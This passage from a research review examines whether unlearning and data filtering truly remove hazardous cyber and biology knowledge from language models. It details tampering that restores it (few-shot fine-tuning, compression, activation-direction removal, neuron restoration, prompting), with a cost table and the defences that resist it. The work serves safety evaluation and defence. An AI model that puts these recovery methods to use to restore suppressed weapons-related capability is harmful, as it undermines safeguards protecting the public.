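By contrast, some treated models regained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them. A small gain after tampering is reassuring only if unlearning had first caused a large loss. *TRIAGE* also describes a case in which unlearning had badly damaged the model's general abilities and relearning partly repaired them. The model's score on the forgotten material rose, but a general repair would raise that score in any broken model, so the rise is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge in particular had returned.

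The best explanation of why unlearning that scores well is also easy to reverse comes from studying the models' internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI developer Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had been treated with various methods to make them forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge.

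Shone and Dunlap gathered part of their evidence without tampering with the models, by comparing the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. The models seemed to have forgotten the subject when judged by the answer letters they chose, but Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct text first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some correct answers may be easier to spot by their wording, so a model that never learned the subject might beat the 25% expected from guessing. Wording alone seems unlikely to explain scores above 50% in so many models.

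According to Infobae, the methods with the best scores behave like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text, which makes certain neurons (the small units that make up each layer) 20 to 100 times more active. The resulting noise disrupts the calculation of the answer. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end, which also damages its handling of other text. This explains the pattern in *TRIAGE*. A narrow switch does well on the standard tests because it lowers the score on the target subject and spares everything else, but an attacker then has only a small mechanism to disable.

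凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press article on the same work, reports that in some models, Shone and Dunlap brought some suppressed answers back to first place by returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the suppression depended on the specific neurons they had selected. On models treated with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

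Restoring neurons to their earlier state is more useful as a diagnostic than as an attack, because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. It shows that the knowledge was still there and that very little was blocking access to it. The result is less informative about the nine models that did not rank the correct text first. They may have lost the knowledge, or they may retain it in a form that this measurement also fails to detect.

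Nearly all of this concerns factual questions. *Suppression is not Deletion* comes a little closer to skills by studying code-writing models of about seven billion parameters. Developers may want such models to stop using commands that software libraries have dropped. After four standard unlearning methods, simple classifiers using the models' activations could still tell outdated patterns from current ones. Programmers use this kind of knowledge in practice, but it is far from knowing how to break into a system.

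### The Microsoft and Massachusetts result

Carefully designed prompts can also recover unlearned knowledge without altering the model, including types of prompt that earlier testers had reported as ineffective. In the most publicised example, from late 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". Microsoft Research's own summary, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), is more measured and describes a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery.

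Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested unlearning on invented author biographies from the TOFU benchmark, not on knowledge of weapons or hacking. They fine-tuned one three-billion-parameter model on all the biographies, applied each of four unlearning methods to two of them, and asked 40 questions about those two authors using eight families of prompt, which gave 1,280 responses in all. The 84.3% is the success rate against RMU (270 of 320 responses). The lowest rate was 72.8%, against NPO.

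The same prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning, so by this measure unlearning achieved very little. But it did well on the standard measure, which compares a model's behaviour on the forgotten material with that of a reference model trained only on the other authors. A score near one means a close match. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.999, yet the prompts succeeded against it 74.7% of the time.

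These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge scored each response from zero to one for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. One of the researchers checked ten hand-picked responses and found that the judge was right about seven. It wrongly gave 0.739 to a response that had invented occupations for both of an author's parents, so a confident wrong answer could count as a leak. That sample is too small to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

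A comparison with a model never trained on the biographies would have helped, because some of the answers are easy to guess. In the paper's example of a successful recovery, the model says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never seen his biography might well guess that from his name. Gupta and colleagues had such a model for the standard measure but do not report how often the prompts succeed on it. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much of the 84.3% reflects memory rather than guessing or lenient marking.

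The result also appears to conflict with an earlier one. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference removed nearly all of the invented birthdays they had taught a model by fine-tuning, and Gupta and colleagues also used newly taught facts. Lenient scoring may explain part of the difference, and so may gentler unlearning, since the two teams used different methods and models. The Massachusetts experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a standard unlearning measure and still state the supposedly forgotten fact. It doesn't measure how easily anyone could recover hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

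### What recovery costs

The table groups these results by what an attacker has to do and shows how much data and effort each method takes. The last row involves no tampering and is for comparison.

| Class of tampering | Access needed | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated examples | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Ten examples | Most of the hazardous capability of RMU models (Łucki and colleagues) |
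| Fine-tuning on loosely related public text | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | A small set of harmless text | Harmful biological knowledge in one case, memorised passages in another |
| Relearning with a fixed budget | Weights | The same for every method | From almost nothing to 27.8 percentage points (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*) |
| Compression | Weights | No data or training | About 80% to 84% for gradient ascent (*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*) |
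| Removing a direction from the activations | Weights | No retraining, but some expertise | Correct answer ranked first: from 32–47% to 72–84% for two methods (Shone and Dunlap) |
| Restoring selected neurons | Weights of both the unlearned and the original model | A few dozen neurons, plus the work of finding them | Some suppressed answers return to first place (Shone and Dunlap) |
| Prompting only | Ability to send the model text | Repeated automated attempts | Success rate of 72.8% to 84.3% on invented facts, against 87.5% before unlearning (Gupta and colleagues) |

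The recovery column mixes several measures, so a higher number in one row does not necessarily mean that class of tampering is more effective. For example, a rise of 27.8 points in accuracy and a recovery rate of 80% could describe much the same outcome.

Most of the hazard-related figures are also scores on multiple-choice questions, and nobody in these experiments tried to carry out an attack with a restored model. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone attack a computer system. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice tests may obscure what an unlearned model writes when it answers freely, so a model could score badly and still produce useful text.

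Tampering that adds no knowledge can restore, at most, what the model had before unlearning. This limits the danger shown so far, because the models whose sizes these papers give have between three and eight billion parameters, and a model that size may never have been much help to a weapons builder. The limit is less reassuring for larger open-weight models, some of which score higher on WMDP. It is not yet known whether their knowledge could be restored as easily. Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, but users also have a stronger reason to compress it.

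The methods differ too much for the worst result to represent them all. Ten unrelated examples undid RMU, but nobody has shown that ten would undo every other method. *TRIAGE* found wide differences under an identical budget, and a simple change of measurement did not recover the answers from nine of Shone and Dunlap's 23 models. A developer using a different method could fairly object that the RMU result may not apply to its model. To support that objection, it would have to run the low-effort attacks itself, including on the compressed version, and publish both how far the model's accuracy fell after unlearning and how far it rose after tampering.

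## Can unlearning be made to withstand tampering?

Since 2024, several teams have designed unlearning methods to withstand attackers who can alter the weights, each based on a different explanation of why ordinary unlearning fails. On models of eight or nine billion parameters, the best of these methods keep scores on hazardous-knowledge questions close to guessing after fine-tuning that undoes most of RMU's effect, while reducing general ability only a little. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the methods' own designers, and an earlier method with similar claims failed when outsiders repeated its tests.

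### Training against a simulated attacker

An ordinary unlearning loss measures how the model behaves when the developer finishes work on it. An attacker will fine-tune the model before using it, so the loss ought to measure behaviour after that. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) on this idea. It looks for weights θ that minimise

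λ_TR · E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text, L_retain protects the model's other abilities, and the two λ values set the balance between these two terms.

TAR first applies an unlearning step much like RMU, which an attacker could easily undo. The training program then copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker might, and calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it worse at the hazardous subject. It applies that change to the original model and repeats the cycle 750 times. Applying the copy's change to the original is an approximation, because it may not be feasible to trace exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of 64 training steps.

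The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's prediction error, it became enormous for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back. A loss that rewards entropy, meaning probability spread over many possible next words, eventually remained effective throughout the simulated attack.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU cut this to 31.2%, and the attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average, a recovery fraction of 86%. TAR cut it to 28.1%, and the same attacks raised it only to 35.2%, a recovery fraction of 17%. In chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR's average score after the attacks stayed within four percentage points of random guessing.

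Making the models resistant lowered their accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects by 10.6 points on average, and by 12.6 in the biology version. Some attacks also worked, which the averages across attacks don't show. TAR held up unevenly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular technique that takes less compute because it trains only a small number of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers can patch such gaps one by one, but an attacker needs only one that remains unpatched.

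### What outsiders found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the TAR team's own code to repeat three of the original attacks on the biology version of TAR. They tested the newer of two released models, as the TAR team had asked. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the training examples. Changing the seed was enough to make the defence fail in some runs.

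Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method by Rosati and others that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards noise. Rosati and others had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test always presented those examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one in two of the settings they tried.

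Results also differed drastically after other small changes, such as switching to another implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, slightly adjusting its settings, or altering the template for the test questions. Qi and colleagues kept their attacks on both defences almost entirely within the limits the designers had set, so they were testing the methods against what the designers had claimed.

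The result about random seeds shows why an average is the wrong figure for a security claim: an attacker can repeat the attack and keep only the best run. If an attack has a one-in-five chance of working on any given run, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claim for TAR. According to Qi and colleagues, the version they examined claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning across 28 attacks. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" across 26 attacks. It cites the re-test and thanks five members of Qi's team for discussions. Both papers appeared at ICLR 2025.

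Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may make attacks harder in some cases, and they don't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They want developers to make narrower claims, and they give the example of safe ratings, where one grade certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Flattening the loss

TAR simulates whole attacks, which takes a lot of computation. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Fan and others applied to unlearning in 2025, replaces the simulated attack with the most damaging small change to the weights:

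min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, δ is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. The inner maximum finds the nearby weights at which the model does best on the forget set, and the outer minimum adjusts the model so that it does badly even there. In practice, training estimates δ with one step of length ρ in the direction that raises L_forget fastest. If training succeeds, the loss is flat around the unlearned model's weights, so the model still does badly on the forget set after a small change in any direction.

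SAM flattens the loss only within a radius ρ of the model's weights, so it may not help much against an attacker whose fine-tuning moves the weights further than that. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested SAM on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's held-out method. On cybersecurity, relearning brought a model treated with NPO and SAM back to 57.7%, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. On biology, SAM lowered the score after relearning from 66.7% to 61.9%; the original model had scored 64.0%. One of the paper's more encouraging SAM results, for a different base method, appears with the same five numbers under cybersecurity and under historical dates, so at least one of the entries is probably a copying error.

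### Sparing what harmless knowledge shares

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, kept TAR's simulated attacker but restricted which changes reach the model. Their method trains one copy on hazardous text at length, where TAR trains many copies briefly. It calculates each weight's unlearning update on that copy, then applies the update only if training on the retain set would push the weight the same way:

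update = g_unlearn if sign(g_unlearn) = sign(g_retain), otherwise 0

The aim is to avoid damaging other abilities, because repairing a damaged model takes a lot of further training. Sondej and colleagues also suggest that a simulated attacker helps because ordinary unlearning may leave the relevant parts of the network dormant, and training cannot adjust inactive parts. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates them, so the next update can change them.

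MUDMAN beat TAR by 40% under a fixed relearning budget, and in the WMDP test Sondej and colleagues rejected any run that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point. But they had removed TAR's first stage to compare only the core algorithms, and their largest model had about one billion parameters. Without unlearning, the model in the WMDP test scored only 43.5% in biology, so there was little knowledge to remove. They also did not use held-out facts, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the method removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover.

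Two members of that team then diagnosed the problem more fully in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025). Their example is making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening what the model has learned about capitals in general, or about what kind of word should follow "is". In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned Paris also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly.

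This may explain why relearning works so well. If unlearning mostly damages general mechanisms that hazardous and harmless facts share, then training on any text that uses those mechanisms, even harmless biology text, will repair them. The hazardous facts then come back because unlearning barely changed them.

CIR filters the shared part out of each update. For a single piece of text, the update to a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors:

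ΔW ∝ g aᵀ

Here a is the activation entering the layer and g is the gradient, which describes how the layer's output should change. CIR computes the average of each over the forget set and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most from one text to another. It treats the average and these components as general knowledge, subtracts them from a and g, and builds the update from what remains, a′ and g′. For another input x, the update changes the layer's output by an amount proportional to g′(a′ · x). If x consists only of directions removed from a, then a′ · x is zero and the output doesn't change.

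Sondej and Yang stop unlearning as soon as the model's error on ordinary text rises by 0.1%. They chose this limit after 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attacks never raised accuracy on hazardous material above the level it had reached when the damage crossed 0.1%, so the unlearning done before that point held. Deeb and Roger allowed 5% damage, which may partly explain why they recovered so much.

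This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who got lasting forgetting from gradient ascent only by wrecking the model. Both findings could hold if forgetting can be made to last either by destroying so much that relearning cannot rebuild it or by changing only what the attacker's data does not exercise. TAR's 10-point loss would then be both a drawback and a warning sign that its forgetting may not last, because relearning repairs general damage most easily.

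Sondej and Yang report that, after an attack on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR had lowered biology accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival method, and cybersecurity accuracy 30 times as much. These multiples are large mostly because the rival had so little effect. Accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so the rival lowered biology accuracy by half a point or less.

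Sondej and Yang used CIR to unlearn a few hundred facts, but making a model safe in biology would involve orders of magnitude more. They say existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material. Unlearning transferred poorly between languages. In their small example, the update that removed Paris in English was 16% as strong in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. CIR also treats whatever is common across texts as irrelevant, which they think would fail for general tendencies such as deceptiveness.

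### Reaching the minor components

Xiao and colleagues measured directly which changes relearning reverses. They took the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, found their principal components, and tracked each one through unlearning and relearning. Unlearning mostly moved the few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along minor components. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along component k that relearning undoes after T steps:

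recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that component, and c is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. The derivation assumes that training changes the weights only slightly, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts how long an actual attack would take.

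Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average and the dominant components from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so training has to remove the knowledge through the minor components. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which before unlearning scored 57.6% on their cybersecurity questions, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU. "MLP breaking" is a loss from the CIR paper that disrupts the parts of each layer thought to store most facts.

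| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned → relearned | Biology: unlearned → relearned | MMLU after unlearning (cybersecurity / biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 52.8 / 45.5 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 61.8 / 58.7 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.4 / 60.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 65.0 / 64.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 65.3 / 64.9 |
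| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.7 / 64.5 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU barely helped without CIR, but the two together brought the recovery fraction down to 18% in cybersecurity and 9% in biology, with less than one point lost on MMLU. SAM did little for NPO, but combining it with CIR gave the best cybersecurity score of all. Xiao and colleagues also tested CIR with and without MCU on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Adding MCU reduced the rebound in every case, though sometimes by less than half a point.

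The gaps between the last three rows are less reliable than they look. The held-out fifth contains only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions, so a difference of three points could be due to the choice of questions. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many components to remove by looking for low accuracy after relearning, which favours their method in the comparison. With a poorly chosen number, the biology model's accuracy returned to 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone.

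Layered unlearning, which Qian and others proposed in 2025, is another defense against the same attack. It splits the forget set into parts and unlearns them cumulatively, training the model at each stage to retain the parts not yet unlearned. Each part should then have its own suppression mechanism, so that relearning one part does not restore the others. This resembles the case that Deeb and Roger admit their test would miss, in which a method hides facts separately without removing them. A good held-out score would therefore be weak evidence that layered unlearning had removed anything.

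### Surviving compression

CIR and MCU were built to resist fine-tuning, but Xiao and colleagues leave compression to future work. That could be a serious gap, because the rounding used in compression can erase unlearning's changes to a model's weights when those changes are kept small to spare its other abilities.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how small such changes are. If a developer will accept an increase of at most ε in the loss on the retain set and spreads the unlearning over n weights, each weight can move by no more than about

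√(2ε / (n · F))

where F is the average sensitivity of the retain loss to a weight. For an eight-billion-parameter model, they get about 2 millionths. The smallest gap between the values available in a common 4-bit format is about 840 millionths, so nearly all the changes disappear. Reaching that gap within the same damage limit would mean changing fewer than 0.001% of the weights.

The method, MANSU, first uses circuit attribution to estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the hazardous answers. It then limits unlearning to the parts that contribute most, about 3% of the weights. Among these, it leaves unchanged the weights that matter most to the retain set. Finally, it enlarges any remaining change smaller than the gap to equal the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 4-bit compression lowered the unlearned model's biology score by a further four points, and MMLU stayed within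 three points of the original. Models treated with the competing gradient-based methods regained up to five points according to the paper's abstract, but six to seven according to its introduction. Either rebound is much smaller than the recovery of about 80% that *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* reports for gradient ascent on a different test.

Sadhu and colleagues' claim that survival under compression is guaranteed seems too strong. The 4-bit format spaces its 16 values unevenly, so a weight in one of the wider gaps can move by the width of the smallest gap and still round to the same value. Their estimate of sensitivity also looks too high. By their own formula, moving 3% of the weights that far should ruin the model, yet it lost only three points on MMLU. Even if it held, the guarantee would cover rounding but not fine-tuning.

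### Distilling the unlearned model

All these methods edit weights that once held the hazardous knowledge. Distillation starts with other weights. A "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" across a large body of text, usually by minimising

E_x[ KL( p_teacher(·|x) ‖ p_student(·|x) ) ]

where KL measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Developers already use distillation widely, often to make smaller and cheaper models.

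In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an idealised form of unlearning by training a model to imitate an "oracle" that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning reversed the unlearning, so a model can evidently match the oracle's outputs and still retain the unwanted capability. But when they trained a randomly initialised student to imitate an unlearned model, the student learned the desired behaviour without the unwanted capability.

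A blank student starts with no hazardous knowledge and learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the teacher's hidden knowledge does not affect those outputs, training does not push the student to acquire it. Some knowledge could still leak through, because a teacher trained with gradient ascent or NPO may systematically avoid the correct answer, and a student that copies this avoidance also picks up information about the answer. Leaving hazardous subjects out of the distillation text would reduce this risk.

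The main drawback is that a blank student has to learn language, science and everything else again, which could take a large part of the compute used for pretraining. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), reduces this training by starting from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly overwritten by random noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also leaves more for distillation to rebuild. In effect, UNDO does the kind of broad damage that Xu and colleagues found to be irreversible, then restores the wanted abilities from a teacher that doesn't show the unwanted ones. Lee and colleagues report that it also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. A developer who was already going to distil the model would only have to add the unlearning step.

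### Which newer methods outsiders have tested

CIR and SAM have had some outside testing, because Xiao and colleagues ran both alongside their own method, MCU. They also designed an adaptive attack on methods that change activations. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model until its activations match the original's. This raised CIR's cybersecurity score from 19.1% to 35.8% and its biology score from 20.5% to 31.8%, about the same as under ordinary relearning. With MCU added, the scores after the attack were 28.7% and 28.0%. The attack requires the original model, so it is a stress test and not a realistic threat. Xiao and colleagues were also testing their own method against a rival one.

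The evidence for MUDMAN, MCU, MANSU and UNDO so far seems to come only from the teams that built them. Given how TAR performed under new random seeds, their figures are best read as measures of resistance to the attacks their designers thought of. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that the problem is not limited to TAR.

Attackers can also use methods other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that research on tamper resistance has focused too heavily on fine-tuning, when someone running a model on their own hardware can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources. TAR and MUDMAN were tested only against fine-tuning, and Xiao and colleagues did not try jailbreaks. To rely on any of these methods for an open-weight model, a developer would need results for the same model under fine-tuning,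 compression and changes to its activations, but none of the teams reports all three.

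## Is a model that never saw the material safer?

All the methods described so far start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering removes that material from the training data before training begins. If the filter works, the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover, so an attacker needs the missing material to teach it the subject, whereas several of the attacks on unlearned models needed none. A well-filtered model is also a baseline that was never trained on the material, which most tests of unlearning on hazardous science have lacked.

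Experiments since 2025 show that filtered models resist tampering better than unlearned ones, sometimes by a wide margin. They also suggest that an attacker with the right data can overcome that resistance for less than $100.

### Training without the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first checks each document against a list of technical terms. It keeps the roughly 92% of pretraining documents that contain too few of these terms to need further review. The rest can go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates whether the text concerns hazardous biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used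 to train the model.

The strongest filter dropped every document the term list had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. A weaker version used the classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, acknowledge that this approach threw out many benign documents. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

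O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the WMDP test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, the model never saw the options side by side, and its score depended on the probability it gave each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test.

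For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training. Like RMU, this method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. It does so by pushing them in directions unrelated to the original ones. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the other test.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this tampering as the models with post-training safeguards. When they then fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is the clearest evidence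 that suppressed knowledge differs from absent knowledge. Compressing a filtered model by rounding its weights should not restore the knowledge either, since rounding adds no information.

Filtering did worse against direct manipulation of the activations, which raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The same attack failed on the second test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

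The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats, so that the models would be misinformed rather than just ignorant. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology tests.

### When the material is in the prompt

A model can use a fact in its prompt without having learned it in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed, even though the answer was in the prompt. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

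O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness may matter little in practice, because someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That argument is persuasive when a single passage contains the answer, but less persuasive when a model can search for many papers, work out which ones matter and combine them, which the test did not cover.

The same property could be useful for a closed model, because the provider could offer everyone a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

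### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops a whole text, even when only one sentence is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous capability, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

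They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens and tested two ways of handling them. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford measured a filtered model's medical knowledge by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, but their performance in biology fell only slightly.

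The 7,000-fold figure describes how little the model knows, not how much training it would need to learn the material. To measure the latter, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, the model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

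That last ratio is much smaller than the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The experiments differed in subject, in the method they compared with filtering and in how they measured resistance, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that no fixed multiple describes how much better filtering is than unlearning.

### How much a filtered model still knows

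Filtering produces a baseline model that never saw the hazardous material only if the filter catches nearly all of it. Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then loses useful knowledge too. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through.

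Filtering hazardous subjects out of training data has had mixed results. At the AI developer Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) filtered out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model still beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, but by a margin 33% smaller than without filtering. Casper and colleagues cite another experiment on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics or on general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

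Even if the filter misses no documents, a model may infer part of the filtered subject from related material that the filter allowed. The data company Scale AI, describing joint research with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge, and has to test it for hidden knowledge as it would an unlearned model.

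### The protein-model study

In October 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published the most detailed measurement so far of what it takes to undo filtering (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studies models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They are trained to predict amino acids that have been hidden in a protein. Scientists use such models to estimate what a mutation will do or how a protein folds. Developers usually release them with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus.

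Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters on a collection of about 50 million proteins. At each size, they compared a model trained on the full collection with models trained on filtered versions of it. The filters ranged from removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the collection) to removing only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1%).

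Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins at every size, and the effect grew with size. For the 650-million-parameter model with the broadest filter, the average prediction error on viral proteins rose by 0.161 nats, so the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability than the unfiltered model did. On other proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size.

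The second task was predicting the effects of mutations, scored by the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 in the one with 650 million, with no statistically significant change in the smaller models. The third task was predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds. Accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models, while accuracy on other proteins stayed about the same or improved slightly.

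The losses behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. Predictions of mutation effects got almost no worse for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove there. A regulator concerned about a particular virus would learn little from the overall average.

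Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computation recovery took for the models trained with the broadest filter. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the dollar figures use the researchers' prices.

| Model size (parameters) | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting viral mutation effects |
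|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1–1.50) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
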